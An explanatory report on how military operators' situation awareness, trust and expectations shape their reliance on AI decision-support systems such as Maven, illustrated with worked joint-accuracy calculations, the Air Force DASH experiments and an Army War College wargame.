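# How Perception and Expectation Shape Cooperation with AI Advisers in Military Command

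## Command decisions and the advisers now used in them

A military AI adviser is an AI system that gives a person an identification, an assessment or a recommended action, which the person may accept or reject. Official texts call it an AI decision-support system. Armed forces use such systems to pick out vehicles in drone footage, summarise intelligence and propose plans. The United States has relied heavily on them in its war with Iran, which began in February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the war was still going on nearly nine months later.

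A person still decides whether to act on the adviser's output, and may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. That decision depends largely on how the person sees the situation, what they take the adviser to be, and what they expected of it beforehand. Research on this question began earlier and is more extensive in civilian fields such as medicine than in armed forces. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say in *What is Human in Judgment?* that there are still few behavioural studies of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine, among military users.

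### Who collects, who proposes, who approves

Command and control is the authority that a designated commander exercises over assigned forces to accomplish a mission, together with the people, equipment and procedures involved. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) distinguish command, which sets the intent and starting conditions, from control, which adjusts those conditions as the situation changes.

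Commanders have staff to help with both. According to the Army circular *TC 1-05*, the intelligence officer in a US Army headquarters (the S2 or G2, depending on the size of the unit) turns raw information into intelligence, and the operations officer (S3 or G3) runs operations and recommends who should get scarce resources such as ammunition. Other staff officers cover their own fields, and each is expected to "aggressively seek information" and work it into their recommendations, according to a handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned.

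The Department of the Army's *Staff Organization and Operations* sets out the planning procedure in seven steps. The headquarters receives a mission, and the staff analyses it. The staff then develops courses of action, or candidate plans for the commander, works through how each might play out, and compares them. The commander approves one, and the staff turns it into orders.

In a division this work goes on for several fights at once. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a paper on planning for large-scale combat, describes one cell that controls the current fight, a second, with five posts, that prepares the next, and a plans cell of nine that works further ahead. A fully manned plans cell needs about two days for the whole procedure, and the commanding general approves the result at a regular briefing. Army observers at large exercises noticed that planners often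 go straight from developing a course of action to targeting, skipping the step in which the staff tests it. Software that produces candidate plans faster does not help with that step and could make it easier to skip.

Decisions to strike a single target run on a shorter cycle. An analyst finds and identifies an object, a targeting team matches it with a weapon and checks it against the rules, an authorized officer orders the strike, and analysts assess the result.

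Information and recommendations travel up this chain, but responsibility stays with the commander. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Army Research Laboratory, write that commanders depend heavily on their staff to process and analyse information and make recommendations. Commanders at every level must ensure that everyone under them obeys the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, the orders that state when a force may shoot. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, also puts a human in charge of any team of people and AI, partly because humans are legally and morally accountable for their actions. Madison and colleagues add that someone who presses a button on a computer's indication, without understanding the situation, does not exercise meaningful control.

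Commanders depended on advice long before AI. A general who approves a plan has seldom watched the drone footage behind it. With an AI adviser, some of that advice comes from software, and the operator, meaning anyone who works with the software directly, may be several steps removed from the commander who approves the plan. An analyst who accepts a wrong label from the software passes it up the chain of command as fact.

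### What the advisers produce

The main American example is the Maven Smart System, whose chief contractor is the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the system gathers drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on a single map. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Users can go from a detection to a strike order without leaving the program. In the process they see three kinds of output, which differ a good deal in how easily a person can check them.

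The simplest is identifying an object or target. Computer-vision models search live video and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a potential target. Analysts then review and validate the labels. An operator can often check a label against the picture on the screen, though a picture of a building may not show who uses it now.

Large language models write intelligence assessments. Maven Threads processes documents that users upload, and other assistants answer questions in plain language. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and find patterns across thousands of detections. The analyst still judges the text and decides what to pass on. Checking takes more work here because the analyst has to go back to the underlying reports.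 Kahn and colleagues observe that AI errors now often look plausible.

Maven also proposes courses of action. After an operator selects a target, the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The operator compares them by time, distance and fuel, chooses one and orders the strike. Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, offers broader options. Its AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps on their own) continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders keep every decision.

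Richard and colleagues sketch how an AI planner of this sort might work. Separate subordinate agents would model supplies, strike options and what intelligence to collect, and a coordinating program would merge their outputs into complete plans. A commander cannot check a plan against a photograph and can judge its quality only after it is carried out. Even then, nobody learns how the rejected plans would have gone.

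### Fielding in late 2026

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that a wider Marine Corps licence took effect on 1 October. Terrill (2026) describes the system in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* as open to every command in that service. NATO allies also use Maven. The user counts measure access but don't show how people use the system once they log in.

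In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that the same display serves front-line operators, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the President. Stanley also reported that GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models, has 1.2 million users and that its agents do jobs ranging from searching statutes to giving guidance on the law of armed conflict.

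Other armed forces also have AI advisers. Kahn and colleagues list Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which generated targeting recommendations in Gaza, and Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which pool battlefield sensor data to produce recommendations.

Speed is the main attraction of these advisers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that took 2,000 in 2003. In the Iran war, Harper reports, Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, promised in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and said AI can cut processes that take hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true, but they leave doubt about how much the human decides. The strike on a school in Minab, on the first day of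 the war, has increased that doubt.

The model behind an operator's display can also change. Maven used Anthropic's Claude as its language model into 2026, but Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed "any lawful use", and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. When CSIS wrote, it was unclear which model would replace it. A new model may fail in different situations from the old one, even if the display looks the same to the operator.

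### An aircraft on the radar

In a hypothetical case, an air-defence officer on a warship watches an unidentified aircraft approach. It does not answer the radio, and the officer at first judges it hostile. The AI adviser then labels it a civilian airliner. The officer has perhaps two minutes to decide whether to fire.

The officer's *situation awareness* consists of noticing the aircraft and its course, understanding what the radio silence may mean, and projecting where the aircraft will be in two minutes. *Perception of the adviser* is how the officer sees the machine. The officer may regard it as an instrument like the radar, a junior colleague, or an expert with better sources, and may attribute competence or motives to it accordingly.

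An *expectation* is a prediction about the adviser's behaviour, including how often and where it will be wrong. The officer might expect it to be right about airliners nineteen times in twenty, and less often near a busy coast. The *mental model* is the officer's idea of how the adviser works, which produces such predictions. If the officer knows that the software matches an aircraft's radio signals against flight schedules, he or she can foresee errors with a delayed flight or a military aircraft that transmits a civilian code. The success rate alone would give the officer little basis for predicting these errors.

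*Trust* is the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, a definition that *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) takes from the researchers Lee and See. *Reliance* is a behaviour. If the officer holds fire because of the label, he or she has relied on the adviser, with or without trusting it.

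Reliance often derives from trust, but either can occur without the other, so Küper and colleagues go too far in defining reliance as behaviour that derives from trust. Suppose the officer thinks poorly of the software, but a second aircraft has appeared and the ship's standing procedure is to accept the label unless there is evidence against it. An officer who holds fire for that reason is relying on software he or she doesn't trust. Kahn and colleagues allow for something like this when they mention procedures that require operators to carry out a recommendation without critical thought. Another officer might think the software is excellent but work under rules that require a fighter pilot to look at the aircraft first. This officer waits and acts on the pilot's report alone, without relying on the software. Predictions of the two officers' behaviour based on a questionnaire about trust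 would be wrong in both cases.

Whether it is wise to follow the label depends on something nobody aboard yet knows, namely what the aircraft is. That gives four outcomes.

| | Officer follows the advice and holds fire | Officer rejects the advice and fires |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right: an airliner** | Appropriate reliance. The airliner flies on. | Under-reliance. The ship shoots down an airliner. This is algorithm aversion if the officer rejected the label because it came from a machine. |
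| **Advice is wrong: an attacker** | Over-reliance, or automation bias. The attacker gets through. | Appropriate reliance. The officer stops the attacker. |

*Appropriate reliance* therefore covers two of the cells, accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, and applies to each case separately. *Calibration* means that, over the long run, the adviser is as reliable as the officer expects. An officer who correctly expects one label in twenty to be wrong is well calibrated, but may still follow the wrong one.

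The table shows only one form of *automation bias*, the error of commission, in which someone acts on incorrect guidance. Kahn and colleagues also describe errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. On the ship, an omission would occur if the software never flagged the aircraft and the officer, busy elsewhere, never looked at it. The officer would have no label to follow, so this error fits the table only if the lack of an alert counts as advice that nothing is wrong.

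*Algorithm aversion* is harder to identify, since it depends on why advice was rejected as well as on the result. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. It is less certain that they rejected it because it came from a machine. They may have held on to a first impression, as they might have if a human colleague had contradicted them.

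Researchers can separate these outcomes by recording participants' first answers before showing them the advice. Küper and colleagues did so with 223 civilian dermatologists, who had an average of 15 years' experience and classified 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant. When the AI's advice could have corrected a mistaken first answer, the doctors took it in 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10 percent. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases, or 86 percent. Their accuracy rose by only about 1 percent on average.

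Kahn and colleagues used the same order of events with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The comparison matters for cases like the *Vincennes* because it distinguishes people who are averse to the algorithm, and ignore it more than the analyst, from people who are stubborn and ignore both equally.

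## When following the adviser improves the decision

One good outcome is weak evidence that an officer uses an adviser well. Even an officer who always accepts the AI's label, or always rejects it, will eventually make a right decision, such as sparing an airliner or stopping an attacker. Researchers therefore compare how often the person and the AI reach the right decision together, over many cases, with how often each is right alone.

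*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses *human augmentation* to mean that a human and an AI together do better than the human alone, and *synergy* to mean that they do better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Other researchers call synergy *complementarity*. Armed forces that require a person to decide may care mostly about augmentation, but comparing the pair with the AI alone still shows them whether the human check removes more errors than it adds.

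### Twenty-nine disagreements in a hundred

Suppose the officer on the warship has to classify each approaching aircraft as civilian or hostile. The officer is right 80 percent of the time, and the AI adviser is right 85 percent of the time. Their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to misclassify an aircraft the officer got wrong than one the officer got right.

Out of 100 aircraft, both get 68 right (0.80 × 0.85) and both get 3 wrong. The AI alone is right about 17, and the officer alone about 12. They disagree, then, about 29 aircraft. Where they agree, the officer has no advice to accept or reject, so the value of the adviser depends on what happens in those 29 cases. If *a* is the rate at which the officer accepts right advice in a disagreement, and *b* the rate at which he or she accepts wrong advice, then

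joint accuracy = 0.68 + 0.17*a* + 0.12(1 − *b*)

An officer who ignores the AI (*a* and *b* both 0) stays at 80 percent. One who accepts everything (both 1) gets 85 percent, the same as the AI alone. An officer who accepts half of the right advice and a tenth of the wrong advice reaches 87.3 percent, which is better than the officer or the AI alone. This officer still rejects right advice on 8 or 9 aircraft in every hundred, and each of those rejections would count as under-reliance if cases were judged one by one.

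To be more accurate than the AI alone, the officer must accept right advice more often than wrong advice. If the officer accepts both at the same rate, joint accuracy stays between 80 and 85 percent, however much advice the officer accepts. Joint accuracy exceeds the AI's only when 17*a* − 12*b* is greater than 5, where *a* and *b* are the proportions of right and wrong advice the officer accepts. An officer who accepts half of the right advice must therefore accept no more than 29 percent of the wrong advice.

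Real people may fall well short of that. If the officer treated advice as the civilian dermatologists tested by Küper and colleagues did, with *a* at 10 percent and *b* at about 14 percent, joint accuracy would be 80.0 percent and the adviser would provide no benefit. The dermatologists did gain slightly, but only because the AI had many more chances to correct them than to mislead them.

The formula covers only a choice between two given answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that with more than two possibilities, a person and an AI may settle on an answer that neither proposed at first. For example, an officer might identify an aircraft as an attacker while the AI identifies it as an airliner, and their disagreement might prompt a second look that reveals a friendly patrol aircraft.

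*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) provides some evidence that this kind of gain is real. People working alone answered 55.5 percent of questions correctly. People working with the language model GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o did alone, and they improved even on questions that it could not solve by itself, which they could not have done by copying its answers. A staff that argues over a draft plan is probably closer to this situation than to the officer's two-way choice. But GPT-4o is now an old model, and a stronger one would leave fewer questions on which a person has something to add.

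### Shared mistakes

Independent errors are a generous assumption. The officer and the AI may be looking at the same radar track, and a false transponder code can fool both. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the probability that both are wrong as

P(both wrong) = *e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

*e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates (0.20 for the officer and 0.15 for the AI), and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. When *ρ* = 0, the second term disappears and the result is 3 percent, as in the first example. The table shows the effect of a rising correlation when the officer still accepts half of the right advice and a tenth of the wrong advice.

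| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Disagreements | Joint accuracy | Joint accuracy if the officer always chose correctly in disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 29.0% | 87.3% | 97.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.3% | 20.4% | 85.6% | 92.7% |
| 0.5 | 10.1% | 14.7% | 84.4% | 89.9% |

The officer and the AI now make errors on the same aircraft more often, so they have fewer chances to correct each other, even though neither has become less accurate and the officer treats advice as before. When the correlation between their errors reaches about 0.4, the pair does no better than the AI alone, and at higher correlations it does worse.

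Guo, Wu and Yiu also prove, within their model, that above a critical correlation no rule for choosing between two answers by confidence can beat the better partner. The disagreements that remain at such high correlations are mostly cases where both partners have weak evidence and are close to guessing. Their simple formula for the critical correlation holds only when both partners are barely better than chance. For this officer and adviser it gives 3.15, but a correlation cannot exceed 1.

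An armed force that buys the adviser with the best test score may therefore not get the best joint decisions. If the 85 percent AI, with errors correlated at 0.5, is replaced by one that is right only 80 percent of the time but errs independently of the officer, joint accuracy rises from 84.4 to 86.4 percent. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) reports a similar effect from combining two kinds of model, one suited to building the user's trust and the other to correcting the user's errors. Each was less accurate alone than a standard model, but team accuracy was up to 9 percent higher with the combination.

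Agreement between the officer and the AI is also weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. With independent errors, they are right in 68 of the 71 cases where they agree, or 96 percent. At a correlation of 0.5, this falls to 88 percent. People may not account for this. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own readings. Their average performance did not improve. An officer who wrongly treats the AI's judgment as independent will be too sure of an identification whenever the AI agrees with it.

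### When one error is worse than the other

Joint accuracy counts every error as one, but shooting down an airliner and letting an attacker through are very different errors. Let *p* be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, given everything the officer knows, including the AI's label. Let *C*ₛ be the cost of shooting at a civilian aircraft and *C*ₘ the cost of missing an attacker, each compared with making the right choice about the same aircraft. If the officer fires, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*ₛ. If the officer holds fire, it is *pC*ₘ. Firing has the lower expected cost when

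*pC*ₘ > (1 − *p*)*C*ₛ, that is, when *p* > *C*ₛ / (*C*ₛ + *C*ₘ)

If a wrongful shot and a missed attacker are equally bad, the officer should fire when the probability that the contact is hostile is above 50 percent. If shooting down a civilian aircraft is nine times as bad as missing an attacker, the threshold rises to 90 percent. For a small drone that might be survey equipment but might also carry a bomb, a miss is worse than a wrongful shot. If it is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20 percent.

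*p* depends on how common hostile aircraft are as well as on the AI's accuracy. Suppose half of the aircraft that approach in this way are hostile, and the AI correctly labels 85 percent of the hostile aircraft and 85 percent of the others. A hostile label then makes *p* 85 percent. If the threshold for firing is 90 percent, the officer should hold fire, even though the label is probably right. An observer who recorded only that the officer rejected the label might mistake this for algorithm aversion.

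If the officer had also independently judged the aircraft hostile, *p* would be 96 percent and firing would be justified, given the harm assumed for each kind of error. If the officer's and the AI's errors were correlated at 0.5, *p* would be 88 percent and the officer should again hold fire. The rarity of hostile aircraft affects *p* even more. If only one approaching aircraft in ten is hostile, the AI's label raises *p* to 39 percent, and two independent hostile judgements raise it to 72 percent.

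Weighting some errors more heavily than others can also reverse the ranking of two teams. For example, in 1,000 identifications, one team might make 127 errors, 64 of them shots at civilian aircraft, while another makes 150 errors, 30 of them such shots. If a shot at a civilian aircraft counts nine times as much as any other error, the more accurate team scores 639 and the less accurate one 390, where lower is better.

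Someone has to choose the ratio, and that is a moral and political decision that can't be settled by testing accuracy. In practice, much of it is set by the rules of engagement before the officer sees the aircraft. An unlawful shot remains unlawful even when the probability is above the threshold. The officer may also have a third option, such as making another radio call or having a fighter inspect the aircraft. Waiting is worthwhile if the new information could change the decision and would arrive in time.

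### Too little reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases

Appropriate reliance is usually defined as accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. By this definition, whether an officer relied appropriately depends on what the aircraft turned out to be. An officer who follows a label that had a 95 percent chance of being right still counts as over-reliant if the label was wrong.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this definition does not separate the ability to know how often the AI is right in general from the ability to judge whether it is right in the case at hand. They also point to a contradiction in the research. In several studies where the pair did better than the person but worse than the AI, the researchers found that most of the loss came from people accepting wrong advice, even though such a result would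 naturally suggest that people relied too little on the AI.

In their framework, Guo and colleagues at Northwestern University define the *reliance level* as the probability that a person follows the AI when they disagree. The officer who accepts half of the right advice and a tenth of the wrong advice follows the AI in 9.7 of 29 disagreements, a reliance level of 33 percent. Guo and colleagues then compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both recommendations and picks the one with the better expected payoff.

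The calculation for the officer uses four figures. The *baseline* is the higher of the scores from always following the AI and never following it, here 85 percent. The *benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's score. It would be 97 percent if the evidence always showed which of the two was right, so cooperation could add at most 12 points. The third figure is the score of an ideal decision-maker held to the officer's reliance level. This decision-maker would also follow the AI in 9.7 disagreements, but only where it was right, and would score 89.7 percent. The fourth is the officer's actual score, 87.3 percent.

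The officer loses 7.3 points, from 97 to 89.7, by following the AI too rarely. This is the *reliance loss*. The officer loses another 2.4 points, from 89.7 to 87.3, by following it in the wrong cases, which is the *discrimination loss*. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the 12 points available, giving about 61 and 20 percent. This officer would gain most from accepting more advice, if he or she could do so without getting worse at judging which advice to accept.

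A second officer accepts the AI's answer in 17 of the 29 disagreements, exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker, but picks the 17 at random. Joint accuracy is 82.9 percent, worse than the AI's 85 percent alone. The reliance loss is zero, so the entire shortfall of 14.1 points from the ideal is discrimination loss. Adjusting this officer's general level of trust would achieve little, because even complete trust would only raise joint accuracy to the AI's 85 percent.

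This resolves the contradiction, since people can follow an AI too rarely overall and still lose a lot by following it in the wrong cases. The framework scores decisions by payoff, so it can also account for errors of unequal severity, such as a wrongful shot that counts nine times as much as a miss.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments with civilians. In the first, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers, which made the experiment a poor test of cooperation. In the second, participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The pairs did better than either the human or the AI alone, but captured only a small part of the available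 gain. Participants relied on the AI somewhat too much, as the original researchers had suspected, but most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. In the third, participants predicted whether a defendant would be re-arrested, and did better when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no.

The method's weak point is its benchmark, because when every case is unique, nobody can observe how often the AI is right in cases exactly like it. Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper bound that treats each outcome as knowable, as the 97 percent in the example does, and this makes people look worse than they may be. They checked their conclusions against a lower bound calculated by grouping similar cases.

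Some people also seem to be better than others at telling good advice from bad. Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz (2026), in *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, gave 780 employed adults in Türkiye 24 workplace problems with AI recommendations of varying quality. Scores correlated with measured reasoning ability and working memory, and more weakly with what participants reported about their dealings with AI. None of the problems was military, but the result is a reason to doubt that an officer who feels comfortable with AI will be good at catching its errors.

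### How often pairs beat their better half

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but did not achieve synergy, because they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. The meta-analysis combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together.

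The result depended largely on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI (−0.54). One of the experiments shows this pattern across different tasks, using the same design and an AI with the same accuracy, 73 percent. People classified pictures of birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. In the formula, such people would have a high *a* and a low *b*.

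This is uncomfortable for armed forces that rely on a human check to make a strong AI more accurate. However, the participants included doctors, students and paid online workers, and the results varied widely between experiments. About 85 percent of the effect sizes came from tasks where people chose among fixed options, and the average result on those was a loss (−0.27). On tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the average was a small gain (0.19) that could have been due to chance. Identifying an aircraft is a choice among fixed options, while drafting a plan is closer to a creation task.

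Most of those experiments predate generative AI, but results with newer systems are similar overall. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI. By October 2026 it had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, pairs again did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (−0.35).

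The newer analysis also found better results where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance. An example would be software searching hours of video while an analyst works out what a building is used for, rather than both judging the same picture. The finding is a reason to run experiments on dividing the work, but it doesn't prove that division helps, because it is a correlation across very different studies and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

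### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run its own comparisons with military personnel. In the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, software teams spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The first three sprints, all in 2025, each focused on one part of that job.

DASH 1 dealt with deciding which actions are possible and permissible against a given object. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a simulated combat scenario with their existing tools and training, then worked through similar scenarios with the new software. Average decision time fell sevenfold, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions. Its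 errors were "on par with human error", according to Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the programme. Because the unaided run came first, practice may explain part of the improvement.

DASH 2, a July 2025 experiment, compared how human-only crews and crews with AI tools chose a weapon for a target that had already been identified. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams, with accuracy on par with theirs. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

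The software produces about 300 options per problem, and a person has to find the bad ones. In one case only 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, which would mean about 90 invalid options out of 300. A single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the valid share above 90 percent. As an example of a bad option, Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the programme, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software could propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

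In DASH 3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel and AI tools drew up courses of action. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of the options people produced. The machine-generated plans took less than a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes.

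The comparison is between the best of several tools and the typical human result, and the conditions favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately put participants under time pressure and given them problems outside their normal training (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the company behind the 97 percent tool had reformatted the data and rewritten the text so that its software could use them. Experienced planners working on familiar problems might do much better than 48 percent.

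These figures also compare the AI with people, and don't measure the accuracy of plans that people chose or corrected with the AI's help. If planning were a choice between two options, and the operator and adviser made errors independently, an operator who is right 48 percent of the time could raise the accuracy of a 97 percent adviser by at most 1.4 points by correcting its errors. Rejecting a tenth of the adviser's correct advice when the two disagreed would lower accuracy by 5 points. But reviewing a plan is a different task from writing one in an hour, and a battle manager who couldn't have written a valid plan in that time may still notice that an infrared weapon won't work through cloud.

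The 2026 experiments have not yet filled this gap. In May the Air Force combined the tools for all three functions in a larger exercise, MASH. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, a captain who took part said his team completed five or six taskings in the time one had taken a week earlier. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said analysis of the data was still under way and cited early signs of faster decisions. Another DASH in July again included baseline runs and runs with the companies' tools, but the official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no performance figures. To find out what the battle managers add, the Air Force would have to score three sets of plans for the same problems: the crew's own, the software's, and those the crew approved after seeing the software's.

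## How advice changes what the commander sees in the situation

The warship calculations treated the officer's own judgement as fixed before the advice arrived. But an officer who sees the AI's label before studying the radar may never form a separate judgement. The advice then affects what the officer looks at and how they interpret the radar picture, as well as their final choice.

### Noticing, understanding and projecting

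The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley set out the most widely used model of situation awareness in 1995. It has three levels, perception, comprehension and projection, which people go through repeatedly as the situation changes. An officer who misses an aircraft's turn will probably misjudge its destination too, however well they reason.

An adviser can find what people overlook, such as a vehicle that appears for two seconds in six hours of drone video. It can also hide things. If the display shows only tracks above a certain threat score, a slow aircraft on an odd course may never reach the screen, and the officer has no reason to wonder about it.

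An adviser affects comprehension by supplying a ready interpretation. It can combine course, speed, altitude and transponder code into the label "airliner" faster than a person could. But the officer may not realise that the label rests almost entirely on the code, which a military aircraft can imitate. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) expects machines to do more to sort data, detect anomalies and generate possible explanations, while people do less to assemble the picture and concentrate on what it means. That division may be hard to maintain, because explaining the data already involves interpreting it.

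Advice at the projection level can lead a commander to consider only one possible future. If software that calculates where an aircraft will be in two minutes draws only the most likely path, the officer has less reason to prepare for the others. Errors are also harder to catch at this level. As Pfaff points out, nobody can verify a prediction of enemy intent in advance, and people may still dispute it afterwards.

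### Recognition and the second look

An Army staff is supposed to develop several courses of action and compare them. Experienced people under time pressure rarely work that way, according to the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied fire commanders in the 1980s. The first chief he interviewed said, "I don't make decisions," and claimed that he just followed protocol, though he then admitted the protocol was unwritten.

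Klein reported in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* that fire commanders compared two or more options side by side in fewer than 12 percent of cases. In over 80 percent, they recognised the situation as typical and knew from experience what to do. *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), from Klein's training firm, ShadowBox Training, gives the number of these recognised cases as 117 of 134 decision points. A decision point is a moment when a novice might have acted differently from the expert. Commanders made 78 percent of their decisions in less than a minute.

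In Klein's recognition-primed decision model, recognising a situation brings four things to mind together: the cues that matter, the plausible goals, what should happen next, and a typical action. The commander may then imagine carrying out the action, and goes ahead if it seems to work. If it doesn't, the commander changes it, tries another or reconsiders the situation.

Commanders' expectations about what should happen next also help them check whether they have recognised the situation correctly. Suppose a commander takes a fire for an ordinary kitchen fire and expects water to subdue it. If it keeps burning, the commander has reason to look again, and may find that the main fire is in the basement. This can work even if the commander never doubted the first judgement, as long as they notice that the fire isn't behaving as expected.

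The model depends heavily on experience. Most of the exceptions among the 134 decisions came from one incident lasting several days, in which the firefighters faced unfamiliar conditions and called in consultants. These decisions were also made by civilians. ShadowBox Training says later research found the same pattern among soldiers and fighter pilots, but it sells training based on the model, so it is not a neutral source.

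The primer doesn't discuss AI, but its model suggests that how well an officer checks an AI adviser's interpretation could depend on the officer's own experience. An officer who has tracked hundreds of airliners can accept the adviser's label "airliner" and still expect a steady climb along an air corridor. If the aircraft dives, the officer will be surprised and look again. This check may even be stronger than usual, because the label comes from the adviser and the expectation comes from the officer. A new operator who has rarely identified an aircraft unaided has few expectations about how an airliner should fly, and may see nothing odd in the dive.

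The check is also weaker if the adviser provides the follow-up information. If the display keeps showing that the track is "consistent with an airliner", an operator who reads that message instead of the altitude is comparing the adviser's first answer with its second. Even an experienced officer may explain away a surprise by assuming that the software has information he or she lacks. Someone who made the identification personally could not explain the surprise that way.

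### A flawed plan at the Army War College

Anchoring occurs when an early answer keeps influencing later judgement, even after contrary evidence arrives. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a possible case from a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. The game concerned the Pacific, and the players were taking a course for staff officers of theater armies, the headquarters that run Army operations across a region. One team could use Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran the language model GPT-4o on a classified network.

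The organisers at first discouraged the team from using AI because of what they had seen in earlier games. As soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution. Its plan looked valid but ignored resource limits, which the players discovered thirty minutes into the game. One of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team was slow to adjust and nearly lost.

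The thirty minutes and the remark may have different causes. A team that has spent half an hour building on a plan will be reluctant to drop it, whoever wrote it, which is anchoring. Someone who appeals to the machine after learning of the flaw is giving weight to the machine's approval itself, which is closer to automation bias. To separate the two, the organisers would have to give another team the same flawed plan and attribute it to a human planner. The evidence is what observers noticed about one team and one remark, and Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call it "anecdotal and experiential".

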